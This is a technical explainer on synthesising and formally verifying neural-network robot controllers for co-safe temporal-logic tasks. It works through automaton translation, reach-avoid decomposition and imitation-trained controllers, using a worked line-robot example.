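# Building neural-network controllers for temporal-logic tasks by searching an automaton and verifying each transition

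## The control problem and the terms needed to state it

In temporal-logic control, a designer writes a robot's task as a logical formula and then looks for a controller whose behaviour provably satisfies it. The usual language is linear temporal logic (LTL), a logic for stating what must hold along a sequence of states. Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs. Roboticists adopted it because it handles order well, such as visiting one place before another or staying out of an area until some condition holds. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) argue in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that reward functions and demonstrations, the more common ways to specify a learning robot's task, express such tasks poorly.

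A controller is a function that maps the system's current state to a control input. Controllers are increasingly neural networks, which can handle complicated dynamics but are hard to inspect and can react sharply to small changes in their input. One family of methods aims to prove that neural-network controllers satisfy a temporal-logic formula specifying the task. These methods convert the formula into a finite automaton, treat each transition as a short control task for one network, and accept that network only after formally verifying that it performs the task.

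### State, input and closed loop

The state of a system is the list of numbers that, together with the input, determines what the system does next. *Verified Compositions of Neural Network Controllers for Temporal Logic Control Objectives* (Wang, Kalluraya and Kantaros, 2022) uses a simulated drone whose state has six numbers, three for position and three for velocity. The drone's control input has three numbers, which depend on pitch, roll and thrust. In *Verified Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Control for Stochastic Systems with Temporal Logic Tasks* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a ground robot's state is its position on the floor and its heading, and its input is a forward speed and a turning rate.

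The dynamics are the rule that gives the next state. In discrete time, where t counts steps, the rule has the form

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t))

with x for the state and u for the input. The 2022 paper assumes that f is linear and known: the next state is one matrix times the current state, plus another matrix times the input, plus an offset, and all of these may vary with time. The 2023 paper drops both assumptions. There f may be nonlinear, a disturbance of bounded size enters at every step, and a simulator can stand in for the equations.

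Real robots move continuously, so a discrete-time model is an approximation. One standard method, forward Euler integration, assumes that the rate of change stays constant during each step: x(k+1) = x(k) + f(x(k))·Δt, where f now gives the rate of change. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, use it to produce discrete-time versions of the benchmarks in a friendly annual competition between verification tools.

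A controller and the system it controls form a closed loop, in which each state determines an input and each input produces the next state. Verifying this loop is harder than verifying the network alone. Even if the network keeps its output within a bound for every state in a given range, the robot may drift out of that range over twenty steps. *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues, 2021) therefore defines closed-loop safety as a property of the controller together with a model of the robot and its surroundings, over the whole planning horizon.

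The networks in this literature are small. The drone's controllers have two hidden layers of 30 neurons each, and the ground robot's have two layers of 40. The 2025 competition included a cruise-control network with five layers of 20 neurons and a steering network with a single hidden layer of 500. The standard example in the *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026) is still a feedforward network used as a feedback controller. Most of the networks use the activation function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Since motors have limits, Wang and colleagues project the network's output onto the set of allowed inputs before applying it.

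### A robot on a line

A much smaller system is enough to follow every step of the method by hand. A robot moves along a line, and its state is one number, its position. Its dynamics are

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t)

so the input is simply the distance it moves in one step. Region A is the interval [3, 5] and region B is [8, 10]. The robot starts anywhere in [0, 1]. Its task is to reach B eventually, and not to enter B until it has been in A.

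Two controllers are available, one for each region. Both have the form u = 0.5(c − x), with c = 4 (the middle of A) for the first and c = 9 (the middle of B) for the second. Each moves the robot half of the remaining way to c at every step. Either one is also a neural network with two hidden neurons:

u = 0.5·ReLU(c − x) − 0.5·ReLU(x − c)

Only the first neuron is active to the left of c, and only the second is active to the right. The output is 0.5(c − x) in both cases, so the network computes the linear rule exactly.

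Suppose the robot starts at 0 and uses the controller for A for two steps, then the controller for B for three. Its positions are 0, 2, 3, 6, 7.5 and 8.25.

### Labels and temporal operators

The formula mentions regions rather than positions, so each state has a label, which is the set of regions that contain it. The labels along the run above are ∅, ∅, {A}, ∅, ∅, {B}, where ∅ is the empty set. Labels can also record facts other than location. In an office-robot example from Manganaris and colleagues, each label contains the room the robot is in and, when it applies, the fact that someone is using the conference room.

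Labels exist only at the time steps. The robot above moves from 6 to 7.5 in one step, so the label sequence would not show that it crossed a forbidden strip at [6.5, 7]. A proof about the labels therefore covers only the sampled motion, and the designer has to choose a time step short enough, or margins wide enough, that the motion between samples does not violate the task.

LTL builds formulas from region names, the connectives "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "or" (∨), and operators that refer to time. The 2022 and 2023 papers take "next" and "until" as basic and define the other operators from them. The last column shows each operator applied to the run from 0 to 8.25, evaluated at time 0.

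| Operator | Plain reading | Example | On the run above |
|---|---|---|---|
| ○φ (next) | φ holds at the next step | ○A: the robot is in A one step from now | false; it is at 2 |
| φ U ψ (until) | ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step before that | ¬B U A: no visit to B before the first visit to A | true; A comes at step 2 |
| ◇φ (eventually) | φ holds now or at some later step | ◇B: the robot gets to B | true; B comes at step 5 |
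| □φ (always) | φ holds now and at every later step | □¬B: the robot never enters B | false |

"Eventually φ" is short for "true until φ", and "always φ" for "not eventually not φ". Until is a strong operator: φ U ψ is false if ψ never happens, however long φ lasts. So ¬B U A alone already obliges the robot to reach A. The full specification for the line robot is

◇B ∧ (¬B U A)

and the run satisfies it.

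### Reach-avoid tasks and co-safe formulas

The most common building block is the reach-avoid task, which is to reach a target region without entering forbidden ones first. Authors write it in two ways, which differ in how long the robot must avoid the bad region. Yin, Gao and Yu (2024), in *Formal Synthesis of Controllers for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, write ◇Goal ∧ □¬Bad, which requires the robot to stay out of the bad region forever. Wang and colleagues write ◇Goal ∧ (¬Bad U Goal), which requires this only until the robot reaches the goal.

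Only the second version is co-safe. A formula is co-safe if every sequence that satisfies it has a finite "good" beginning, one that guarantees the formula is satisfied however the sequence continues. For example, once a robot has reached the goal without entering a bad state, it has satisfied ¬Bad U Goal, whatever it does next. The formula □¬Bad is not co-safe because, after any finite run, the next step might violate it.

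The two papers by Wang and coauthors restrict themselves to co-safe formulas and describe the restriction as leaving out "always". Taken literally that is too loose, because ¬◇¬φ means the same as □φ and contains no "always" sign. Yin and colleagues give the tighter rule, which also allows negation only directly in front of a region name. The restriction excludes patrol tasks, such as the requirement in the office example that the robot visit two offices again and again without end. It leaves deliveries, sequences of visits and choices between targets. The drone-delivery example in the 2023 paper is typical:

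◇ℓ1 ∧ ◇ℓ2 ∧ (¬ℓ1 U ℓ2) ∧ (¬(ℓ3 ∨ ℓ4 ∨ ℓ5) U ℓ1)

The drone must deliver at ℓ2, then at ℓ1, and must not fly over the buildings ℓ3, ℓ4 and ℓ5 before the second delivery. After that delivery, the formula permits it to fly anywhere.

### The problem

Wang and colleagues define their 2022 problem with four givens: a set of possible starting states, the dynamics, a co-safe formula, and a finite library of trained neural-network controllers, one for each region. The task is to determine whether some control strategy makes the closed loop satisfy the formula from every state in the starting set, and to find such a strategy if one exists. A control strategy is a finite sequence of controllers from the library, each assigned a number of steps to run. For the line robot, "controller for A for two steps, then controller for B for three" is a candidate. The run from 0 shows that it works from one starting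 state, but a solution must work from every state in [0, 1].

The same sequence of networks and the same durations must work for every starting state. Within each leg, the network reacts to the current state, but the controller switches to the next network after a fixed number of steps, whether or not the robot has arrived. Only the check done beforehand can ensure that the robot arrives in time.

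The 2023 paper assumes that each network was trained to drive the system into its region from any state, but it does not require that the training worked well. Yin and colleagues distinguish verification, which checks whether a given closed loop meets its specification, from synthesis, which finds a controller that makes it do so. The problem here involves both, because the networks are fixed but their order and timing must be chosen.

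The 2023 version adds the disturbance and its known bound to what is given, allows a simulator in place of equations, and requires the formula to hold with probability one.

### Why compose several networks

A single network could in principle carry out the whole task, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that existing tools could verify one. In the line example, the controller for B completes the task alone, but only because of the numbers chosen. Its first step takes every start in [0, 1] to a point in [4.5, 5], inside A, and the robot then goes on to B. If B were centred on 12, the same rule would move the robot from [0, 1] to [6, 6.5] in one step, skipping A.

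The first argument for using several networks, made by Wang and colleagues, is that the data and computation needed to train a single network rise drastically as the task gets more complex. The best evidence for this comes from two earlier papers. In one, *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications*, Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2021) split a specification into subtasks and trained one network for each by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error against a reward. The number of samples they needed grew roughly in line with the size of the specification, while the performance of the methods they compared against fell quickly.

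Ivanov and colleagues made a more direct comparison on a simulated racing car. They first trained single networks to drive a full track, with 32, 64 and 128 neurons per layer when the input was the car's exact state, and 64, 128 and 256 when it was only laser range readings. None completed a lap safely. They also trained separate networks for two kinds of turn, which were mirrored for left-hand turns and reused on the straights. These learned quickly with 16 and 64 neurons per layer. They acknowledge that a single network might have worked if it were larger or trained with a different reward. The experiment therefore supports composition as the easier approach at the network sizes that verification tools of the time could handle.

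Verification is a second reason, though a weaker one for this method. Tools that compute all the states a closed loop might reach must overestimate that set, and Ivanov and colleagues point out that the error accumulates over a long horizon. They fix in advance the region where each segment begins and ends, so each check starts without error from the previous ones. The 2022 and 2023 papers instead pass the set computed for one controller, including its error, on to the next.

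Composition certainly allows reuse. Once a library exists, a new formula over the same regions needs a new search and new checks but no new training. Earlier compositional methods also had this advantage, but according to the 2022 paper, they often came with no safety guarantee, or with only a lower bound on the probability of success from one fixed starting state.

### The method in outline

A program translates the formula into a deterministic finite automaton, a finite graph that reads one label per time step and whose current state records how much of the task the robot has done. Each edge between two different automaton states becomes a reach-avoid task, in which the robot must keep to labels that leave the automaton in its current state, then enter a region whose label moves it to the next one. The method takes the network or networks trained for that region from the library. A reachability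 tool computes, for each time step, a set that contains every state the closed loop could be in. The method accepts the edge if these sets avoid the states the task forbids and the last one lies entirely inside the target. A depth-first search links accepted edges from the initial automaton state to the accepting one. It returns the controllers and their durations, or reports that it found no strategy.

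## Translating the specification into a finite automaton

A formula describes a whole run, but the search works on one stretch of the run at a time, so it needs a short summary of the past that is sufficient to judge what comes next. For the line robot's task, ◇B ∧ (¬B U A), the labels make the exact positions unnecessary, so the summary only has to record whether A and B have each occurred and which came first. A finite automaton has one state for each such summary.

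### Definition

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) consists of:

- a finite set Q of states
- an initial state q₀ in Q
- an alphabet Σ, whose symbols here are the possible labels, so that n regions give 2ⁿ symbols
- a transition function δ, which gives exactly one next state δ(q, σ) for every state q and label σ
- a set F of accepting states

The automaton starts in q₀ and reads the labels of a run in order, moving from q to δ(q, σ) when it reads σ. It accepts the run if the last label takes it to a state in F. *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an underwater vehicle that has to visit a shipwreck and a school of fish in either order. Starting from q₀, the labels ∅, {shipwreck}, ∅, {fish} take the automaton to q₀, q₁, q₁ and q₃ in turn, and q₃ is accepting. The first label belongs to the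 robot's starting position, so a robot that starts inside a region may leave q₀ before it moves.

Because δ has exactly one value for each state and label, the labels alone determine how far the task has progressed. A program that follows the robot therefore needs to track only one automaton state at a time.

### Which formulas have a DFA

A DFA reads finite runs, so it can represent an LTL formula only if a finite run can establish that the formula is true. Co-safe formulas have this property by definition. *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (Weinhuber, Prokop and colleagues, 2026) completes the negation rule above by listing the permitted operators: "and", "or", next, eventually, until and strong release. Strong release, written φ M ψ, requires φ to hold at some step and ψ to hold at every step up to and including that one.

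The shortcut "no always operator" also wrongly accepts a negated until. A robot that stays in A forever without entering B satisfies ¬(A U B), but no finite part of that run proves this. The shortcut also wrongly rejects ¬□¬B, which contains "always" but is co-safe because it is equivalent to ◇B. *Fast Obligation Translation and Synthesis* (Duret-Lutz, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that negating a co-safe formula produces a safety formula, and vice versa. A safety formula is one that a finite run can violate for good but need not ever confirm. The reliable procedure is to push every negation inward until it applies to a region name, and only then check the operators.

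The restriction to co-safe formulas excludes many common properties. Among 55 well-known specification patterns for checking programs, Duret-Lutz and De Giacomo's group counted 37 safety properties that are not co-safe and only one co-safe property that is not also a safety property. Co-safe properties should be more common in robot missions, which usually end. Still, one of the first requirements a designer wants to write is "never enter this area," which is not co-safe.

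LTLf, which is LTL interpreted over finite sequences, permits □¬C, which there means that C is absent from every label up to the last one. Every LTLf formula has a DFA. However, a run that satisfies an LTLf formula may violate it by continuing. For example, a robot that reaches B without touching C has satisfied ◇B ∧ □¬C, but if it then enters C, the longer run violates the formula. This cannot happen with a co-safe formula. A controller for an LTLf task must therefore specify when to stop. *On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* (Alon, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) includes designated terminating states in its definition of a controller.

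A designer can give a co-safe LTL formula to an LTLf tool if every "next" in the formula is replaced with a strong next. LTLf has two versions of "next" because a finite run has a last step with nothing after it, where strong next is false and weak next is true. Weinhuber and colleagues prove that, with strong next, an infinite run satisfies a co-safe formula exactly when some finite prefix of the run satisfies the same formula read as LTLf. With weak next, every finite run would satisfy "eventually, B at the next step", even if the robot never moved. The letter X can lead to this error because it stands for strong next in the paper by Weinhuber and colleagues but weak next in the one by Alon and colleagues.

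### Progressing the formula through the labels

Formula progression is one way to build the automaton. After reading each label, a program rewrites the formula into what the rest of the run must satisfy. The rewritten formulas are the states of the automaton. Alon and colleagues give the rules in a form that also records whether the run could end at that point. In the table, L is the label just read and rest(φ) is what remains of φ after reading L.

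| Formula | What remains after L | May the run end here? |
|---|---|---|
| A | true if A is in L, otherwise false | yes if A is in L |
| ¬φ | ¬rest(φ) | the opposite of the answer for φ |
| φ ∧ ψ | rest(φ) ∧ rest(ψ) | if the answer is yes for both |
| φ ∨ ψ | rest(φ) ∨ rest(ψ) | if the answer is yes for either |
| strong next φ | φ | no |
| weak next φ | φ | yes |
| ◇φ | rest(φ) ∨ ◇φ | as for φ |
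| □φ | rest(φ) ∧ □φ | as for φ |
| φ U ψ | rest(ψ) ∨ (rest(φ) ∧ (φ U ψ)) | as for ψ |

The rule for until follows from its meaning, since φ U ψ holds exactly when either ψ holds now, or φ holds now and φ U ψ holds from the next step on.

For the line robot the starting formula is ◇B ∧ (¬B U A), and there are four possible labels.

- Label ∅. ◇B becomes false ∨ ◇B, which is ◇B. For the until-part, A is false and ¬B is true, so it becomes false ∨ (true ∧ (¬B U A)), which is ¬B U A again. The formula has not changed.
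- Label {A}. ◇B stays as it is. The until-part becomes true, because A holds. What remains is ◇B.
- Label {B}. ◇B becomes true. In the until-part A is false and ¬B is false as well, so it becomes false, and the conjunction with it.
- Label {A, B}. Both parts become true, and nothing remains to do.

Progression has produced three new formulas: ◇B, true and false. A label without B leaves ◇B unchanged, and a label with B turns it into true. The formulas true and false never change. Progression therefore produces no further formulas, and the automaton is complete with four states.

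| State | Remaining formula | ∅ | {A} | {B} | {A, B} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q₀, start | ◇B ∧ (¬B U A) | q₀ | q₁ | trap | accept |
| q₁, A seen | ◇B | q₁ | q₁ | accept | accept |
| accept | true | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| trap | false | trap | trap | trap | trap |

The run from 0 to 8.25 had the labels ∅, ∅, {A}, ∅, ∅, {B}. They take the automaton through q₀, q₀, q₀, q₁, q₁, q₁, and it then accepts. This robot never uses the transitions in the last column of the table because A and B do not overlap, and a later step of the method removes such transitions.

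Wang and colleagues use the same formula, with other region names, as the running example of their 2022 paper. Their automaton has three states and no trap. They list no successor from the start state for a robot that is in B but not in A, although by their definition δ should have a value there. The omission is harmless for the search, because no path through the trap leads to acceptance. It becomes dangerous when someone reuses the automaton to monitor a robot during operation, because a program that treats the missing transition as staying in the same state would report no fault if the robot entered B first.

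Progression alone may never finish, because the remaining formula can keep growing. Consider ◇(A ∧ ◇B), which requires a visit to A and then, at the same time or later, a visit to B. After label {A} the remainder is ◇B ∨ ◇(A ∧ ◇B). After another {A} it is ◇B ∨ (◇B ∨ ◇(A ∧ ◇B)), and each further {A} makes it longer. Translators prevent this by treating each outermost temporal part as a Boolean variable. With x for ◇B and y for ◇(A ∧ ◇B), the two remainders are x ∨ y and x ∨ (x ∨ y), which are the same Boolean function, so the translator merges them into one state. This test, called propositional equivalence, keeps the number of states finite, but it doesn't detect every pair of formulas with the same meaning. For example, ◇B ∨ ◇(A ∧ ◇B) means the same as ◇B, but x ∨ y and x are different functions, so an automaton built this way can have more states than necessary.

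### How large the automaton can get

Every rewritten formula is a Boolean combination of subformulas of the original. If the original has n subformulas, there are 2ⁿ ways to assign them true or false, and a Boolean combination is determined by its value under each assignment. There are therefore at most 2^(2ⁿ) different combinations, so the number of automaton states is at most doubly exponential in n in the worst case.

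The bound is a poor estimate for any particular task. The line robot's formula has six subformulas, counting itself, so the bound is 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion, while the actual number is four.

Some ordinary missions do need large automata, though. If a robot has to visit N regions in any order, which is the formula ◇ℓ₁ ∧ … ∧ ◇ℓ_N, the automaton has to record which regions the robot has already visited, and there are 2^N possible sets. The underwater vehicle has two places to visit, so its automaton needs four states, q₀ to q₃. Ten regions need 1,024 states and twenty need just over a million. No other construction can use fewer states. Suppose two histories differ in whether the robot has visited some region r. A continuation that visits every region except r completes the task after one history but not the other, so the two histories cannot share a state.

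Order constraints make the automaton much smaller. If the robot has to visit the ten regions in a fixed sequence, the automaton only has to track how many the robot has visited, which takes eleven states plus a trap state. A designer who does not care about the order can save a lot of work by choosing one, but the robot's controllers may not be able to carry it out.

The number of labels also grows quickly. Ten regions give 1,024 labels, so a full transition table for visiting ten regions in any order would have more than a million entries. Tools avoid building this table by writing a condition on each edge, such as "B and not A", which covers many labels at once.

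### How translators cope

Translators fall broadly into two groups, which Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025) describe and try to combine in *A Compositional Framework for On-the-Fly LTLf Synthesis*. Compositional tools build an automaton for each part of a formula and join them. Each state of the joined automaton, called the product, is a pair of states, one from each part's automaton, and the product accepts when both of those automata do.

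For example, in the line robot's formula, the automaton for ◇B has two states, "B not yet seen" and "B seen", and the one for ¬B U A has three, "undecided", "satisfied" and "violated". Two of the six pairs can never occur. B cannot be "seen" while the until-part is "undecided", because entering B either satisfies or violates it, and the until-part cannot be "violated" while B is "not yet seen". The remaining four pairs are the four states obtained by progression.

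After each product, a compositional tool minimises the result by merging states that accept exactly the same continuations. Every DFA has a unique smallest equivalent, and Hopcroft's algorithm finds it in time proportional to |Q| log |Q|, where |Q| is the number of states. Minimising early keeps later products small, but the tool still has to build every part in full, including states that turn out to be unnecessary.

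The other approach builds the automaton on the fly, by progression from the start state, and creates a state only when some label leads to it. If the program using the automaton finds its answer early, most of the states are never built. But a tool that has only part of the automaton cannot minimise the whole. According to Li and colleagues, neither approach is consistently better, and each is inefficient on some benchmarks. Their tool, Cosy, solves the parts of a conjunction separately, minimises what it has found and combines the results. It solved some problems that other tools could not.

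Both approaches can also save memory by storing the automaton symbolically. One method numbers the states in binary, so that 1,024 states need only ten Boolean variables, and expresses the transition function as formulas over those variables. Another keeps the states separate but stores the transitions out of each one as a decision diagram. For q₀, the diagram first tests whether the label contains A. It then tests for B, which leads to "accept" or q₁ if A is present and to "trap" or q₀ if it is not. States whose diagrams overlap share the common part in memory.

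Minimising an automaton does not always help when it is stored symbolically. In experiments with a related logic, *Symbolic Synthesis for LTLf+ Obligations* (2026) reports one family of formulas where minimisation removed up to half the states without reducing the number of bits in the encoding. For some other formulas, minimisation slowed the subsequent solving, probably because the encoding had kept the parts of the formula separate and minimisation destroyed that structure.

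### Tools from 2019 to 2026

Wang and colleagues (2022) name LTLf2DFA, released by Francesco Fuggitti in 2019, as a tool for this step. LTLf2DFA rewrites the formula in first-order logic and passes it to MONA, a 1990s program that turns such formulas into automata. *Symbolic LTLf Synthesis* (2017) describes this route and the main alternative at the time, converting LTLf to ordinary LTL, using the Spot library to build an automaton over infinite sequences, and trimming that back to a DFA. No fixed tower of exponentials bounds MONA's worst-case running time on first-order formulas in general. Lisa, the tool in *Hybrid Compositional Reasoning for Reactive Synthesis from Finite-Horizon Specifications* (2019), reduced this problem by building small minimal automata for parts of the formula and switching to a symbolic representation once their products passed a set size.

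Wang and colleagues had none of these difficulties because their drone missions have four regions or fewer. Their formulas also contain no "next", so they did not have to choose between strong and weak next.

Newer tools avoid the detours. *Engineering an LTLf Synthesis Tool* (Duret-Lutz, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) translates LTLf directly into decision diagrams that share their nodes. This approach is implemented in Spot's *ltlfsynt*, which Alon and colleagues report as the top-ranked LTLf tool in the 2025 reactive synthesis competition. A search over neural-network controllers needs only the automaton, but *ltlfsynt* also solves the reactive synthesis problem, in which an opponent controls some of the propositions and the tool must find a strategy that wins against every choice the opponent makes. The competition results therefore measure translation together with this harder problem.

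Spot 2.15, released in 2026, extends the direct method to ordinary LTL formulas that combine safety and co-safe parts, so a co-safe mission no longer has to be converted to LTLf first. Its developers compared it with the previous version and two other translators on 494 formulas, with a limit of 60 seconds each, and it was substantially faster than the previous version. Producing the smallest possible automaton took almost no extra time.

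*Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (Cao, Schewe and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, which used Spot to translate 1,145 specifications from the synthesis competition on a MacBook with an M4 chip and 16 GB of memory. With a limit of 300 seconds, 30 of them (2.6%) ran out of time while the program was building automata. Each specification was a conjunction of 2 to 50 formulas, which the program translated one by one, keeping the product in symbolic form, so the 2.6% covers translation of the separate formulas rather than of whole specifications. The sample also contained only specifications that no strategy can fully satisfy against an opponent, because the paper studies how to satisfy as many of the conjuncts as possible. Depending on the algorithm, between 85 and 140 specifications remained unsolved, so most failures came after translation.

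For a robot with a handful of regions, then, the translation should take little computation compared with the rest of the method. It becomes a concern when a mission has many regions with no fixed order, because the large number of automaton states also slows the search, even if a tool produces them quickly.

### Mistakes to look for in a specification

A translator reproduces the formula exactly, including any errors, which often involve the order of events. The following table lists four formulas that a designer might write for "go to A and B" or "go to A, then B", and shows which of four short label sequences satisfy each one.

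| Labels | ◇B ∧ (¬B U A) | ◇(A ∧ ◇B) | ◇A ∧ ◇B | ◇(A ∧ B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A}, {B} | true | true | true | false |
| {B}, {A} | false | false | true | false |
| {B}, {A}, {B} | false | true | true | false |
| {A, B} | true | true | true | true |

The first two formulas give different results in the third row. ◇(A ∧ ◇B) requires a visit to B after A but does not forbid an earlier one. If B is a clean room and A is where the robot gets disinfected, this formula allows the robot to enter the clean room before it is disinfected. The last formula requires the robot to be in both regions at once, which is impossible if they do not overlap. Running a few sequences like these through the automaton by hand takes minutes and finds most errors of this type.

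"Next" refers to the next label, not a fixed amount of time. Suppose a designer wants a drone to be clear of a landing pad 1.5 seconds after touching it, samples every half second and writes ◇(Pad ∧ ○○○¬Pad). If the designer later shortens the sampling period to a tenth of a second, the same formula refers to 0.3 seconds. Formulas without "next" do not have this problem, because repeating a label never changes whether they are true. Faster sampling can still change whether they are true if a new sample falls in a region that the robot previously crossed between two samples.

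The freedom that a co-safe formula leaves after the automaton accepts, as in the drone delivery above, is easy to overlook when a mission has several goals. In their first case study, Wang and colleagues require a drone to visit ℓ1 and ℓ2 in either order while avoiding the obstacles ℓ3 and ℓ4:

◇ℓ1 ∧ ◇ℓ2 ∧ (¬(ℓ3 ∨ ℓ4) U ℓ1) ∧ (¬(ℓ3 ∨ ℓ4) U ℓ2)

The formula needs both until-parts. Without the second one, a drone that went to ℓ1 first could fly through an obstacle on its way to ℓ2. Even the full formula permits a collision one step after the second visit. Writing □¬(ℓ3 ∨ ℓ4) in LTLf instead rules out collisions until the end of the run, which the designer chooses. A drone still in the air keeps moving after that, so something else has to land it or hold it in place.

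Finally, a formula can be logically satisfiable but impossible to satisfy on the given map. The automaton for ◇B ∧ (¬B U A) is the same wherever A and B lie. If we swap the line robot's two regions, so that B is [3, 5] and A is [8, 10], a robot that starts in [0, 1] has to pass through B to reach A, so the task is impossible. The labels would not show the violation if a controller jumped over B in one step, but the existing controller for [8, 10] lands in B on its first step, which violates the formula.

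Wang and colleagues encountered a milder version of this problem in their third case study, which uses the same formula for the drone. From the chosen starting set, the controller for the first region took the drone into the forbidden region on the way, and the method found no strategy. The task may still be possible, since a different controller might have flown around the forbidden region. The formula and its automaton contain no information about the map or the robot's dynamics, so they cannot be used to tell an impossible task from one for which the method only failed to find a strategy.

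## Turning transitions into control tasks and training a network for each

The automaton reads labels, whereas a controller acts on positions, speeds and headings. Wang and colleagues connect the two by giving every transition a set of system states:

X(q → q′) = { x : δ(q, L(x)) = q′ }

Here L(x) is the label of x, so the set contains every system state whose label takes the automaton from q to q′. If q′ differs from q, this is the transition's trigger set. If q′ equals q, it is the waiting set of q, where the system can stay without changing the automaton's state.

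A controller carries out the transition from q to q′ in H steps if

- x(t) is in the waiting set of q for t = 0, …, H − 1
- x(H) is in the trigger set of q → q′

This is a reach-avoid task. The target is the trigger set, and the forbidden region is everything outside the trigger and waiting sets. If q has no self-loop, which can happen in formulas with "next", the waiting set is empty and the system has to enter the trigger set in a single step.

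The decomposition does not depend on neural networks. *Patching Control Lyapunov Barrier Functions for Temporal Logic Specifications with Bounded Controls* (2026) uses it with another type of controller and describes each transition by a start set, a goal set and an avoid set. *Control Synthesis for Multiple Reach-Avoid Tasks via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) turns a path through the automaton into a chain of reach-avoid tasks and proves that completing the chain satisfies the formula.

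### The sets for the line robot

With A = [3, 5] and B = [8, 10], the four-state automaton for ◇B ∧ (¬B U A) gives these sets:

| Transition | Labels | Positions |
|---|---|---|
| q₀ → q₀ (waiting) | ∅ | below 3, between 5 and 8, above 10 |
| q₀ → q₁ | {A} | [3, 5] |
| q₀ → trap | {B} | [8, 10] |
| q₀ → accept | {A, B} | none |
| q₁ → q₁ (waiting) | ∅ or {A} | below 8, above 10 |
| q₁ → accept | {B} or {A, B} | [8, 10] |

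The accepting state and the trap have only self-loops, so their waiting sets are the whole line. Every position has one label and δ gives one successor for it, so you can quickly check such a table by confirming that the sets belonging to each automaton state cover the line without overlapping.

In the run from 0, positions 0 and 2 are in the waiting set of q₀ and 3 is in the trigger set of q₀ → q₁, so the first task takes two steps. The second task starts at 3, stays in its waiting set at 6 and 7.5, and ends at 8.25.

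The waiting set of q₀ includes the gap between A and B. A robot that jumps over A into this gap has lost time but can still turn back. If it lands in B instead, the automaton enters the trap and the mission fails permanently.

The forbidden region often includes places the robot must visit later. In the main simulation of the 2023 paper, a ground robot must visit ℓ1 and ℓ3 in either order and avoid the obstacles ℓ4 and ℓ5. For the transition that records a visit to ℓ3, Wang and colleagues also require the robot to avoid ℓ1, because entering ℓ1 first would take the automaton to a different state. A route through ℓ1 to ℓ3 would complete the mission, but the method has to treat it as two transitions and check each one.

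For the drone, the regions restrict position but not velocity, so its trigger sets contain states with any velocity. The next controller must handle whatever velocity the drone has on arrival.

### Deleting impossible transitions

No controller can carry out a transition whose trigger set is empty. In the table, q₀ → accept would require the robot to be in A and B at the same moment, so the method deletes this transition before the search begins. If A and B overlapped, the transition would be a valid shortcut and the method would have to keep it.

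When all regions are disjoint, the only possible labels are ∅ and the single regions, so ten regions give 11 labels instead of 1,024. Disjointness can also greatly simplify the automaton. In another simulation, the ground robot has to visit ℓ3, ℓ2 and ℓ1 in that order, and the automaton has four states. Wang and colleagues delete three transitions that skip a stage, because each would require the robot to be in two or three regions at once. This leaves a single chain of three transitions, so there is only one path to choose.

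This deletion uses only the shapes of the regions, so it keeps transitions that the robot's dynamics make impossible. It also keeps transitions whose trigger sets are tiny. For example, if A were [3, 5] and B were [5, 8], they would share only the point 5, and q₀ → accept would remain even though no realistic controller could bring a whole set of starting states to that one point.

### Assigning controllers to transitions

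The library has one controller per region, and each transition gets the controllers for all the regions in its trigger set. For the line robot, q₀ → q₁ gets the controller for A and q₁ → accept gets the controller for B.

Several controllers qualify when the formula allows a choice. In one mission, a drone must visit either ℓ1 or ℓ2, so the trigger set is ℓ1 ∪ ℓ2 and both controllers are candidates. The method tries them in turn and keeps the first that passes the check. This saves time, but the chosen controller determines where the next task starts, and an untried controller might have made that task easier.

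If the trigger set contains no region from the library, the transition has no controller and the method can't use it, even when the move is easy. Suppose A is the only region and the task is to enter A and then leave it, ◇(A ∧ ◇¬A). The last transition triggers anywhere outside A, but the library has no controller for "outside A". Adding a region B and its controller solves this. The transition is complete at the robot's first step outside A, so the robot doesn't have to reach B.

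The forbidden regions in these tasks depend on the automaton state, but each network receives only the system's state. Although the 2022 paper describes its controllers as trained to reach one region while avoiding others, its training procedure mentions only the region to reach. So only the verification step establishes whether a network avoids the right regions on a particular transition. The failure in the drone's third case study is the kind of result to expect from this design.

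### Imitating model predictive control

Both papers by Wang and coauthors train their networks to imitate model predictive control (MPC), which uses a model of the dynamics to plan a short sequence of inputs, applies the first one, and then plans again from the new state. MPC solves an optimisation problem at every step, which can be slow. A trained network instead computes each input with a few small matrix multiplications.

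Training for one region has three stages:

1. A program picks random system states.
2. From each one, an MPC solver computes a sequence of states and inputs that leads into the region.
3. The network learns to output the solver's input for each state.

Each drone controller in the first case study was trained on 16,000 such pairs, a large set for a network with 1,233 weights and biases.

In the 2023 paper, the ground robot's three controllers learned by imitation, with a training set of 4,800 starting states and a test set of 1,200. They reached their regions from 99.8%, 83.3% and 79.2% of the test states. A run counted as a success only if the network took no more steps than the solver had been allowed.

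The weakest of these controllers failed from roughly 250 of the 1,200 states, yet it passed the check on the first leg of the main simulation. The robot started that leg from a small set, 0.1 wide in each position coordinate and 0.02 radians wide in heading. The check covers only the states in that set, and the controller must succeed from all of them. Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular transition will pass. Even a controller with 99.8% accuracy may fail the check, because its failures may lie inside the starting set.

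Imitation is attractive when a good solver and model are available, because it turns control into ordinary supervised learning. But small errors can carry the robot to states unlike those in the training data, where the network's output may be even worse.

### Reinforcement learning on each task

Reinforcement learning needs a simulator and a reward but no solver to copy. Jothimurugan's and Ivanov's groups trained their networks this way.

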